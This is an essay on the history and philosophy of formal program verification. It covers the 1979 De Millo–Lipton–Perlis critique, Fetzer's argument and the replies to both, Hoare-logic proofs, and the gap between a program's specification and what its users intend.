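# The program verification controversy and the gap between proof and intent

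## What a program proof proves

Formal verification means proving, by hand or with a computer's help, that a program satisfies its specification. The specification is a precise statement, usually in a formal language, of what the program must do. The proof derives a theorem about every run of the program from rules about the programming language, using steps that a reader or a machine can check. The idea goes back at least to 1949.

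Computer scientists and philosophers have disputed what a program proof is worth since the 1970s. Two articles in *Communications of the ACM* did most to start the dispute. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs are too long and dull for anyone to read, so they cannot earn the confidence that mathematicians come to have in a theorem. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that deduction can prove facts about abstract algorithms but cannot guarantee what a program will do on a physical machine.

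Verifiers call a program correct if it agrees with its specification. Somebody has to derive that specification from the intent of the people who want the program, and this intent may exist only in their heads. If the specification misstates it, a proof of correctness will not reveal the mistake, because the proof compares the program only with the specification.

Most programmers come to trust a program by testing it. They try it on particular inputs, fix it when the output is wrong, and after enough successes conclude that it will always work. But a program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A routine that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need more than five centuries to try every one. A proof covers them all at once because it reasons about the program's text with letters in place of particular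 values, as algebra does with equations. John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, described the goal as replacing testing on cases with a proof that the user would debug and a computer would check.

### Triples and invariants

The standard notation for this kind of reasoning comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a short paper of 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

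```
{P} c {Q}
```

where c is a piece of program and P and Q are assertions about the values of its variables. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. The triple is true if every run of c that starts with P true, and that comes to an end, ends with Q true. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program; later writers moved them to the assertions.)

One axiom and a few rules are enough to derive triples for simple programs. The axiom covers assignment, x := e, which stores the value of the expression e in the variable x. The precondition is the postcondition with every x replaced by e. If x ≤ 10 is to hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before. The calculation runs backwards, from the end of the program to its start. A rule of consequence lets the prover assume more at the start than the program needs, or claim less at the end than has been proved. A rule of composition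 joins two commands when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second.

Nobody can write out the steps of a loop that may repeat any number of times, so the prover uses a loop invariant, an assertion that is true when the loop begins and that each repetition leaves true. The invariant is therefore true after any number of repetitions, including when the loop stops. At that point the condition that kept the loop going is false, and the prover can use both facts together.

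Xavier Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, uses a loop short enough to prove in full:

```
x := 0;
while x < 10 do x := x + 1
```

The claim is that the integer x equals 10 when the program ends, whatever its value at the start. The precondition is therefore "true", which every starting state satisfies, and the postcondition is x = 10. The proof uses 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 as the invariant.

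1. The invariant must hold when the loop begins. Writing 0 for x in it gives 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 10, which is arithmetic. So {true} x := 0 {0 ≤ x ≤ 10}.
2. One turn must preserve it. The program enters the body of the loop only when x < 10, so at that point x is an integer between 0 and 9. Writing x + 1 for x in the invariant gives 0 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 10, and this holds for every integer from 0 to 9.
3. When the loop stops, the invariant is still true and x < 10 is false. So x is at most 10 and at least 10, which makes it 10.
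4. Composition joins the assignment to the loop: {true} x := 0; while x < 10 do x := x + 1 {x = 10}.

Whoever wrote the proof had to choose the invariant with the last step in mind. The assertion x ≥ 0 is also an invariant of this loop, but on exit it yields only x ≥ 10. Much of the work in such proofs is finding an assertion that is strong enough to give the result and still holds after every iteration.

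A proof of partial correctness shows that the program's result meets the specification if the program finishes. A proof of total correctness also shows that the program finishes. For the loop above, this extra step is easy, since 10 − x falls by one each time through and cannot go below zero. Hoare's rules prove only partial correctness, and his own worked example can run forever. It divides x by y through repeated subtraction: the remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0, and as long as y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved in twelve lines that when the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is less than y. But if y is 0, r never changes and the loop never ends. The theorem is still true, because it covers only runs that finish, and none do when y = 0.

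### A sorting program that does not sort

Suppose someone wants to sort three numbers, in the variables a, b and c, and writes down as the postcondition that the output is in order: a ≤ b ≤ c. A programmer supplies this:

```
a := 0; b := 0; c := 0
```

The program a := 0; b := 0; c := 0 turns (3,1,2) into (0,0,0), and it is correct with respect to the postcondition a ≤ b ≤ c. The proof works backward from the postcondition. Replacing c with 0 gives a ≤ b ≤ 0, replacing b with 0 gives a ≤ 0 ≤ 0, and replacing a with 0 gives 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, which is true without any precondition. So {true} a := 0; b := 0; c := 0 {a ≤ b ≤ c} is a theorem. Because the program always terminates, its correctness is total. This correct program does the wrong thing because of a specification error, which means that the specification fails to express what its author intended.

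The missing clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. Because the program overwrites its input, the postcondition needs separate names for the starting values. Let A, B and C be the starting values of a, b and c. These names do not occur in the program, so it cannot change them. The postcondition becomes "a ≤ b ≤ c, and (a,b,c) is a rearrangement of (A,B,C)". The same three substitutions turn the new clause into "(0,0,0) is a rearrangement of (A,B,C)", which holds only when all three inputs are 0. It is false for (3,1,2), so the proof fails. The ordering clause is still necessary, because a program that did nothing would satisfy the rearrangement clause alone, leaving (3,1,2) unsorted.

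The fixed names A, B and C matter, and Hoare's division example has no counterpart to them. Its postcondition mentions x and y but doesn't forbid a program from changing them. The four commands x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0 satisfy it, since 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 is less than 1, but they don't divide the original x by the original y. Hoare had noted that his formula was a necessary condition for the program's correctness but not a sufficient one.

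The postcondition "true" lies at the far end of this scale. Every program meets it, since "true" holds of whatever state a run ends in. Peter Ladkin used this fact to reply to Fetzer in *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety. He argued that if a specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, one inference proves the program correct, so verification must at least be possible. He immediately added that one also has to check the specification. The reply is cursory, but its logic is sound, and it shows how little someone who has not seen the specification can learn from the word "verified".

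A bad precondition can also allow a useless program to be proved correct. If a sorting specification requires the input to be already sorted, a program that does nothing satisfies it. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program can be proved correct. This can happen by accident in a specification of many pages, when two conditions on the input contradict each other and nobody notices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* treats the specification as the criterion of correctness and malfunction. By that standard, the sorting program does not malfunction when it returns (0,0,0), because this output satisfies the original specification. Anyone who objects to it has to appeal to the intent behind the specification, which the proof does not contain. Hoare wrote in 1969 that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes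 what its user intends, and that his techniques could establish this only if those intentions "can be described rigorously". In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) listed among the permanent limits of verification that it "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". McCarthy conceded this too, and thought redundant specifications would help. In the sorting case, also requiring the outputs to have the same total as the inputs would have ruled out (0,0,0), because the inputs add up to 6 and the outputs to 0.

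### What a proof checker does

Each line of Hoare's twelve-line proof names the axiom or rule that justifies it and gives the numbers of any earlier lines it depends on. Checking a line means comparing symbols. Hoare pointed out that his assignment axiom is a pattern, described "in purely syntactic terms", and that it is easy to tell whether a given text fits it. A proof checker is a program that checks every line of a formal proof in this way, and it needs no information about the purpose of the program being verified.

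Unlike a checker, human readers skim the routine steps of a proof, look for the idea that makes it work, and ask whether the theorem fits with other things they know. They miss slips that a checker would catch, but they would find the sorting program laughable. A checker accepts the program because its proof, three substitutions and a truth of arithmetic, is valid. De Millo and colleagues quote the mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki to the effect that someone who has merely verified a proof step by step has not yet understood it, and step-by-step verification is all a checker does.

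A checker is itself a program and may contain errors, which suggests an endless series of checkers checking checkers. McCarthy answered that a single checker can serve for many proofs, so it is worth a great deal of human scrutiny, and that it can check a proof of its own correctness. He admitted that this does not settle the question in principle, but he thought a bug was unlikely to be exactly the kind that would make the checker wrongly accept that proof.

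### From Turing's routine to the disputes

Alan Turing gave his talk on checking a large routine in June 1949, at the conference in Cambridge that inaugurated the EDSAC computer. He compared this to checking a long addition, which has to be done at one sitting because of the carries unless the checker also has the total of each column and can check the columns one by one. Turing proposed that the programmer similarly attach assertions to points in the routine, so that the checker could take them separately and in any order. To show that the routine stops, the programmer would name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine halts. His example computed factorials by repeated addition. The talk seems to have had little effect. According to the Turing Digital Archive, the printed version contained several transcription errors, and F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones didn't publish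 a corrected text until 1984.

McCarthy wrote about proving properties of programs in papers from 1961 and 1963. He paid particular attention to recursive programs, which call themselves, and treated a program as a mathematical object whose properties follow from its form. According to Leroy, Robert Floyd rediscovered Turing's method in 1967 and generalized it. Floyd wrote an assertion on every arrow of a flowchart and gave rules for turning the annotated chart into a list of logical implications. If all the implications hold, the assertions hold too. Floyd credited the basic idea to Saul Gorn and to Alan Perlis, who later co-wrote the 1979 attack on program verification.

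Hoare applied the method to the text of programs instead of flowcharts. He opened his paper by calling programming "an exact science" because, for any program, "all the consequences of executing it in any given environment can, in principle," be worked out "from the text of the program itself" by deduction alone. Those qualifications matter. Hoare knew that computer arithmetic differs from school arithmetic, and described three things a machine might do when a sum exceeds the largest number it can hold: stop, stay at the maximum, or wrap round to zero. A proof that depends on one of these behaviours rests on an environment assumption, an unproved premise about the hardware, the inputs, the users or the outside world. But Hoare expected deduction to extend through the compiler to the circuits, until confidence in a program was "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

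The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), quotes the "exact science" sentence as the premise Fetzer set out to deny. De Millo and colleagues neither quote nor cite it, but they attack the same ambition, which is to create confidence in software through long chains of formal deduction.

Expectations for program verification varied in the 1970s. Hoare recalled in 2009 that he had not expected widespread industrial use before he retired, and there was none by his retirement in 1999. The designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, were more optimistic. They expected users to verify every Euclid program, so they made no special provision for handling run-time errors. Leslie Lamport defended verification in his 1979 *Letter to the Editor* in *Communications*. In a later note on the letter, he complained that the critics had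 picked on verification's most naive advocates, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them.

The dispute began in 1977 at a conference on programming languages, where the three critics presented an early version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. The full article appeared in May 1979 and drew a batch of letters that November, not all of them hostile. Allan Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* to thank the critics for explaining why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Fetzer's article of September 1988 was received more harshly. One letter, headed *Editorial Process Verification*, denied that verification had ever aimed at an absolute guarantee and blamed the magazine for publishing him. The exchange continued until about 1990. In a comment drafted in September 1989, McCarthy disagreed with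 the conclusions of both articles and complained that neither had looked closely at the proofs that verifiers actually write.

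## The 1979 argument that program proofs cannot earn belief

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not say that program proofs are invalid. They said that nobody has good grounds for believing them. De Millo and colleagues reasoned roughly like this:

1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which others read the proof, retell it, criticise it and reuse the result.
2. Program verifications are long, shallow and specific to a single program, so nobody reads them and the social process cannot start.
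3. Without that process, people can only believe a verification "blindly, as a pure act of faith".
4. Verification therefore cannot raise anyone's confidence in a program.

Most of the article is about how mathematicians behave and how dull verifications are. It offers much less support for the claim that only human readers can make a proof credible, and the replies that have lasted best attacked that claim.

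### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

De Millo and colleagues described a proof as a message. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard and, if they find it interesting and plausible, writes it up. Referees read it first, then the journal's subscribers, then writers for the reviewing publications. People who accept the proof restate it in their own terms, so a theorem acquires more proofs. Gauss found at least six for his law of quadratic reciprocity, and more than fifty are now known. Other mathematicians generalise the theorem, use it in their own work or connect it with another field, and they trust it more each time they find no contradiction.

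Their best example is forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in 1964 to prove a theorem in set theory. Hardly anyone understood it at first, but other logicians then restated it in algebraic terms and found more uses for it. In the 1977 version of the article, De Millo and colleagues reported that half the papers in a random sample from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* depended on forcing.

Most theorems get no such treatment. Stanislaw Ulam estimated that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year. Readers ignore most of them, and sizeable groups come to believe only a tiny fraction. Some of the published proofs are wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Percy Heawood found the fatal flaw eleven years later. More recently, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory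 results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that topologists use to describe the shape of a space. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its own.

These cases show that a published proof is not enough for certainty, but they are weaker evidence that the social process judges proofs well. Mathematicians read Kempe's proof and believed it for eleven years. Motivated experts failed to find the error in the homotopy calculations, and the question was still open when the third proof favored one side. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University drew the opposite lesson in the longest of the letters that *Communications* printed in November 1979 as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. He wrote that mathematicians make such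 mistakes because they do not use computers to check their proofs. Long symbolic calculations tire human readers and are well suited to checking by computer.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in the same batch of letters that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that no "general election" decides which. De Millo and colleagues could have accepted this, since they were asking what entitles people to believe a theorem. But they also wrote that when a theorem survives the social process, mathematicians think formal logic could demonstrate it, even though nobody will ever write out the demonstration. If believing a theorem means believing that such a demonstration is possible, then writing it out and having a machine check it looks like the most direct evidence anyone could have.

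### Verifications that nobody reads

Theorems that spread tend to be easy to state, but the statements that come up in verifying a program usually are not. De Millo and colleagues printed one such statement from the proof of a fast Fourier transform, a routine that breaks a signal into its frequencies. It has five numbered hypotheses and four conclusions, with many nested subscripts. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, a set of notes for students, points out that this is the article's only such example and that the rest of its evidence is informal argument from the authors' experience.

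The critics complained that the verification of even a tiny program can fill dozens of pages with long chains of substitutions that anyone could check with simple algebra. In their view, a reader gets an idea from a deep proof but not from a verification. One research group had suggested hiring teams of "grunt mathematicians" to check the conditions by hand, which the critics took as a sign that automatic checking was far off.

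The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already attacked the 1977 version in a note called *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He agreed that mathematicians need to communicate, and that long formal proofs convince nobody. But he said the critics had portrayed program proofs as too ugly to communicate, even though people in the field were exchanging them and looking for more elegant ones. He also mocked the idea that one line of program should need 66 lines of proof.

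The figure of 66 comes from the critics' story of a programmer who gets a 20,000-line proof for a 300-line program. The story was less of a caricature than Dijkstra thought. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 the verified operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of C. The proof took 20 person-years. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because the critics imagined a machine printing every step, while people had to write the seL4 proof.

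Maurer disputed the claim that nobody talks about verifications. A colleague was trying to prove that an eleven-line sorting program always stops. The program compares neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If a pair is in order, it moves forward one place; if not, it swaps the two and moves back one, except at the start of the list, where it moves forward. Because the position, I, moves back and forth, it cannot serve as the steadily falling quantity that a proof of termination needs. Maurer left without a solution, but a mile down the interstate he thought of U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order, and rushed back to tell his colleague.

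A little experimentation then gave the expression 2U − I + 99. When no swap occurs, U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the expression falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1 and therefore 2U by 2. If the program then steps back, I falls by 1, so the expression falls by 1. At the start of the list, I rises by 1 instead, so the expression falls by 3. The expression never goes below zero, because I is at most 99 while the loop is running.

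De Millo and colleagues answered that Maurer had supported their argument. He could mull over the program on a motorway because it was short, clean and interesting. They doubted that he would do the same for a report writer in somebody's Cobol accounts package, code that is valuable but very boring. Maurer had conceded that people cannot really read a fully formal verification, adding that the same is true of a fully formal proof in mathematics. Ladkin, rereading the article in 2019, also agreed with the critics that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but he didn't think this mattered much.

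### Whether a machine can stand in for readers

Early programmers wrote the steps of a program in English and translated them into machine code by hand. When compilers took over this job, Maurer recalled, people complained that the machines did it without humour and that the code was too long. Programmers now trust compilers and no longer read their output, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

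The comparison with compilers shows that people can trust what they have not read. But they trust compilers largely because they have run so many compiled programs, and De Millo and colleagues counted successful use among the things that make a theorem believable. Trust in a proof checker may therefore need a social process too. That process would apply to the checker, where McCarthy wanted to concentrate human scrutiny, rather than to each proof.

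De Millo and colleagues gave two arguments that machines could not verify programs at all. One was that Bertrand Russell needed three volumes, the *Principia Mathematica*, to derive little more than elementary arithmetic by formal steps. Maurer replied that a computer doing a million instructions a second could check the work's 1,907 pages of formulas in under two hours, assuming 35 lines a page and 100,000 machine instructions a line.

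Their other argument came from the theory of computation. Albert Meyer had shown that a computer would have to fill the observable universe to decide the truth of every formula of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple theory. Maurer answered that trying to decide formulas is not futile just because some attempts will fail. Dijkstra similarly argued that most mathematical theories contain statements nobody can prove, and that mathematicians look for the ones with short proofs. Both were right, because the difficulty of the worst case is weak evidence about programs that people have written to be understood. Maurer conceded that a verifier could be fully automatic only for very simple programs. For other programs, a person would have to supply information about the program, often longer than the program itself.

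Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan gave the fullest answer in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009). They wrote that a proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. Readers have always had to use the same text for both, but a computer can now do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. On this view, De Millo and colleagues described well how mathematicians come to understand a theorem, but were wrong to treat that process as the only way to establish one.

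Mathematicians had meanwhile also run into proofs they could not read. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, involved so much computation that after three years the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* said they believed it but could not check it thoroughly. Hales then started a project to check it by machine. The mathematician Georges Gonthier produced a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kempe's readers had accepted a flawed proof.

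The critics had also summed up their position in two tables of analogies, combined here:

| Mathematics | Programming, according to the verifiers | Programming, according to the critics |
|---|---|---|
| theorem | program | specification |
| proof | verification | program |
| imaginary formal demonstration | (no counterpart) | verification |

In the critics' version of the analogy between mathematics and programming, a program corresponds to an ordinary proof. People write, read and improve it, and it shows that the specification can be met. A verification corresponds to the complete formal derivation that mathematicians imagine behind a proof but never write down.

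Asperti and colleagues could find no source for the analogy that the critics attributed to verifiers. They noted that the critics' own analogy was close to one that researchers were already using to build proof checkers. A type gives the kind of value that an expression produces, such as an integer or a list of names, and compilers routinely check that the types in a program fit together. The Curry–Howard correspondence, which William Howard circulated in a 1969 draft, matches theorems with types and proofs with programs. A rich enough type can state a whole specification, for example that for every input x the program returns a y related to x by R. Checking that the program has this type then amounts to checking a proof that it meets the specification. The correspondence works in languages designed for it, which the Cobol of 1979 was not, but it shows that one can treat programs as proofs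 and still want a machine to check them.

### From small algorithms to production systems

The critics found only one defence of verification attractive, the hope that it would scale up. Verifiers had begun with small algorithms such as FIND, Hoare's method for finding the item of a given rank in a list, and people do read proofs about such algorithms. If large systems are made of small algorithms, the verification of a large system will consist of many small, readable proofs.

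De Millo and colleagues accepted the first part but denied that production software is made of algorithms. By one estimate, more than half of the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages. An algorithm's specification is short and may last for centuries, but a billing system's can be as long as the system itself and change daily. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. They argued that verifying algorithms does not scale up to verifying such systems, just as looking after one sleeping child for an hour does not scale up to raising a family of ten.

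The 1977 version describes what happened to a fast text-search method that Jim Morris had put into an editor at Berkeley and proved correct. A systems programmer who did not understand the method later replaced it with a much slower one. De Millo and colleagues concluded that programmers will choose code they think they understand over better code with a proof.

They also argued that because changing a single line can wreck a program, there was no reason to expect a verification to carry over to a program that differs by one line, or a large verification to be the sum of small ones. And if no verification has any bearing on another, nobody has a motive to read someone else's, and no community can form.

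Maurer called this one of the most important fallacies in the article. Suppose a program calls a sorting routine in twenty places. The prover establishes once that the routine satisfies {P} sort {Q}, and the proof of the main program uses only P and Q at each of the twenty calls. Someone who later installs a faster routine only has to prove that it satisfies the same P and Q. A main program with n subroutines therefore needs n + 1 verifications. Maurer made exceptions for some awkward ways of passing information to a subroutine, and he expected a change in a program to cause a somewhat larger change in its proof.

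Maurer was right about the logic, and Hoare's rule of composition already works this way. But the saving depends on P and Q staying the same, and customers often want a program to do something new. Richard Hill, who wrote to *Communications* in support of the critics, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations that spent 48 per cent of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Of that time, 40 per cent went on enhancements for users and only 17 per cent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. The argument from change gives a reason why verification is so expensive, but it doesn't prove that verification is impossible.

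### "VERIFIED" and the Titanic effect

In the critics' best-known scenario, a programmer puts a 300-line input/output package into an automatic verifier. He comes back several hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". According to De Millo and colleagues, he now knows that his program is provably correct, but still does not know how reliable or safe it is, within what limits it works, or what happens outside them.

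The critics thought the promise of proving programs correct might even do harm. Designers build in redundancy, such as extra checks and ways of recovering from errors, because they know that they do not fully understand a system. Once they believe that they have proved it correct, they tend to remove the redundancy, and when the system fails, nothing contains the failure. The critics called this the Titanic effect, in which a system fails worse the more firmly its designers believe that it cannot fail. Their example was the programming language Euclid, whose designers decided to make no special provision for run-time errors.

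Maurer corrected the scenario in several places. The check would take about as long as a compilation, the programmer would need many attempts, and nobody would have to print the 20,000 lines. The message would also contain more than one word, because the verifier would list the assumptions about the input and the results that the program guarantees. Those assumptions set the limits on the input, and a program can test whether its input falls within them before going on. Any bugs left after that would be specification errors. For example, a verified program might send someone a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. Maurer compared such errors to the trouble that union members can cause by obeying every rule to the letter.

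This is a good answer about what the programmer could find out, but the Titanic effect concerns what designers will do once they feel safe. A list of assumptions protects them only if they read it. The evidence for the effect was thin, though. Euclid was a single design decision, and the critics could not cite a verified system that had failed badly because, by their own account, nobody had yet verified a working system.

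De Millo and colleagues then said the story was unrealistic. The programmer would really find "NOT VERIFIED", make a change, try again and keep getting the same answer. They argued that any human artefact of sufficient size is imperfect, so "the message will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

The conclusion does not follow. Agreement with a specification is a much lower standard than perfection, and even the sorting program that returns only zeros can meet it. Repeated failure is also a normal part of the work, as Maurer said, just as a program seldom compiles the first time. Asperti and colleagues added that programs are long texts in a strictly formal language and usually work, so people can evidently manage formal detail on that scale and ought to be able to write long formal proofs. By 2009 they could cite a verified optimising C compiler, CompCert, and verified parts of operating systems.

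### Reliability in place of perfection

De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to behave more like engineers. Nobody can deduce by logic that a bridge will stand. Engineers arrive at their designs by successive approximation, and they never use "reliable" to mean "perfect". The program SYNCHEM, which worked out how to synthesise organic chemicals, succeeded if it found a synthesis, and De Millo and colleagues did not see how a proof could improve on that test. They also mentioned Reverse Cuthill-McKee, a numerical algorithm that programmers had used for years because trials showed it to be better than its predecessor. Mathematicians explained why only later. Maurer did not see this as a difficulty, because mathematicians prove theorems that depend on unproved conjectures, and a verifier could likewise assume that the algorithm was superior.

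Lamport's letter argued that programmers should have to convince their readers that a program is correct, as mathematicians do with theorems. Before Euclid, he wrote, people could test a geometrical theorem only by drawing diagrams. Euclid taught them to expect a proof, and Floyd had done the same for programs, so a program with no demonstration of its correctness was now only a conjecture. The ACM, which publishes *Communications*, had just printed rules for programs submitted to it. They covered dialects of Fortran, indentation and comments, and asked for test cases but no argument that the program was correct. Lamport's position was far from a defense of 20,000-line verifications and close to the critics' own suggestion that programmers adopt the standards of real mathematical proofs.

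The critics replied that Lamport and Maurer showed an "amazing inability" to tell algorithms from programs. The charge is odd in Lamport's case, because he draws that distinction in a footnote to his letter and scolds the ACM for calling its programs algorithms.

The critics had a stronger argument when they asked for evidence. They wrote that the only possible virtue of verification had been the hope of perfection. They argued that defenders who now said an imperfect proof could still raise confidence had to show it. There was no objective evidence, they said, that verification worked even as well as ad hoc testing, only testimonials from verifiers. Dijkstra had offered one such testimonial when he wrote that everybody knew of cases in which a proof had greatly increased confidence in a program, but he named none. He also complained that the critics confused a love of perfection with a claim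 to have reached it. The critics themselves had no measurements of how well testing worked.

Hoare later gave some support to the argument from reliability. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, recounts that people had expected bugs to make much larger systems impossible without formal methods. Systems grew anyway, and Hoare asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions had turned out false. Cook notes that after another twenty years, systems are far larger and formal methods are still uncommon. Testing and ordinary engineering were evidently enough to build useful software on a scale that few had thought possible without proofs. Nobody compared these systems with versions built using proofs, so we don't know how much better proofs would have made them.

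### How the predictions turned out

Nine of the eleven letters about the article in *Communications* were mostly favourable, and it still has both admirers and opponents. In a later editorial, Maarten van Emden retold the story of the verifier and wrote that more than twenty years of verification projects had not changed how people build software. Donaldson (2010) reported that the article's two surviving authors protested on Lipton's blog when Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of *Communications*, wrote that it looked misguided after thirty years. Lipton (2019) took the title *A Polemical Overreach?* from a complaint by a colleague of Harry Lewis, when Lewis was including the article in an anthology of 46 classic papers. Lewis moderated an online debate on the article in June 2021. *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) describes it as hardly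 a debate, since De Millo, Lipton and Lewis all agreed.

The prediction that no verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a real system was wrong. Lawrence Paulson, a leading developer of proof software, returned to the article in March 2025 in *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification*, and on the same site he describes verification as practical and essential at Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. The prediction that no community could form was also wrong. Users of Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4, referee and reuse one another's work through the Archive of Formal Proofs. The 1977 version was a better forecast on this point, because it ended by suggesting that social mechanisms might yet make program verification more like real mathematics.

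The critics were right that people would not read the proofs of large systems. So far, they have also been right in the more modest claim that opens the 1979 article, that verification would not have the role in software engineering that proof has in mathematics. Mathematicians expect every theorem to come with a proof, but most programs have none. Maurer said in 1979 that proving programs correct had gone from impossible to "merely hideously expensive", and offered to verify a two-page Cobol program that prints cheques for about $10,000. Kleppmann estimates that seL4 took half a person-day of work for every line of code, and guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. He thinks that for most systems, bugs have cost less than proving their absence would have, though he expects AI-written proofs to change that.

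## From what people want to a formal specification

One objection in the 1979 article would stand even if verification were cheap and people enjoyed reading the proofs. De Millo and colleagues gave it a single paragraph. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other, and that step "must necessarily be informal". Written out as premises, the argument is this:

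1. People state the requirement for a program in ordinary language, if they state it at all.
2. A program is a formal object, and so is the specification against which verifiers prove it.
3. Every step of a formal proof leads from formal statements to other formal statements.
4. So no formal proof starts from the requirement. Somebody first has to turn the requirement into a specification and judge, informally, whether the two agree.
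5. A program proof therefore cannot show by itself that the program does what people want.

The first premise has exceptions. A request for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, is already mathematical. But few customers make requests like this, and the conclusion still follows for all other requests.

The step from requirement to specification is informal, but that doesn't mean it usually goes wrong or that a proof is worthless. A programmer who writes no specification also takes an informal step, straight from the requirement to the program. With verification, people compare the requirement with the specification instead, and the proof shows that the program meets the specification. This is a gain if the specification is easier to compare with the requirement than the program would be, which is plainly true for a sorting routine but may not be for a payroll program.

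De Millo and colleagues did not claim that this refuted verification. As "antiformalists" they had no objection to informal steps, and only wondered how verifiers could fit one into a formalist view. They asked whether verifiers thought their formalisations were "somehow incontrovertible", and said they were distressed that anyone disputed the point.

In his letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Maurer admitted that most people in the field, himself included, had long held the view that *Social Processes and Proofs* attacked, though he thought it had been obsolete for at least two years. He now separated program correctness from what he called specification correctness, which means that the specification is what the users wanted. Verifiers could prove program correctness, he wrote, but "we have no way of proving what users want". A demonstration that software is correct therefore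 needed a formal part and an informal part, and neither was valid without the other.

Maurer offered to verify a Cobol program for $10,000, on conditions that fit this view. The customer would have to explain to him informally how the program worked, and he took no responsibility for mistakes in the Cobol manuals, which had misled him before.

### Errors that users find

Maurer thought that specification errors usually outnumber programming errors. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical and econometric software for ten years, thought that they also take more work to fix. In his experience, adequate testing always finds the serious programming errors, which are then easy to fix. He would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. Correcting a specification error, however, often means rewriting much of the system. Hill wrote that neither testing nor proof can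 detect such an error, because the program meets its specification, but that users invariably notice it very quickly.

He was too hard on testing, which, unlike a proof, shows people actual results. A tester who compares outputs only with the specification will miss such an error, but one who asks whether anybody would want the output may catch it, as Hill's users did. A single run on (3,1,2) would have exposed the sorting program that returns only zeros.

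Hill's evidence was the maintenance survey by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, in which enhancements for users took more than twice as much time as emergency fixes and routine debugging. Managers named users' demands for enhancements and extensions as their biggest problem. These figures do not count specification errors. A user may ask for a change because the specification misstated what he wanted or because he now wants something else, and Hill grouped the two cases together as "inadequate or changing" specifications. The survey therefore shows that organisations spent a great deal of time bringing programs into line with what people wanted, but not how much of that time better specifications would have saved.

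Maurer imagined a verified program sending out a cheque for $0.00, and his example helps to explain why people overlook such errors. No clerk would post that cheque, so nobody thinks of forbidding it. If somebody adds a clause against payments of zero, the program may still send out cheques for one cent, which cost more than that to post. Maurer compared the program to union members who "work to rules". Their employer wrote the rules for people with some sense and counted on them to fill the gaps, but whoever writes a specification cannot count on a program to do the same.

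### Whether a specification is just another program

Joshua Turner, who worked for the insurer Penn Mutual Life, doubted that the specification was any easier to get right than the program. A verifier needs the specification encoded in a form that a machine can read. Turner thought this encoding was "nothing more or less than a program", about as long as the program under test and open to the same mistakes. A verifier could then show only that two encodings do the same thing, not that either met the actual requirement, still less the "much more elusive intentions" of the people who had asked for the system. He expected automatic verifiers to become a historical curiosity.

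Turner was right that a verifier cannot check a program against the requirement or the intentions behind it. But his claim about length is false for many programs. Sorting can be specified in two clauses, which say that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. These clauses apply equally to Maurer's eleven-line program and to a fast routine of several hundred lines, because they describe only the result.

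A specification can be precise even if no program can meet it. For example, one can specify a program that takes any other program and its input and reports whether that other program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

De Millo and colleagues treated Turner's letter as another version of the question of who will verify the verifier, although his argument holds equally well if the verifier is perfect. They also asked, reasonably, why anyone should bother programming if writing specifications is less error-prone. Following Turner, they took a specification to be an executable object, and wrote that if it was also more reliable than the program, then the program was "downright dangerous".

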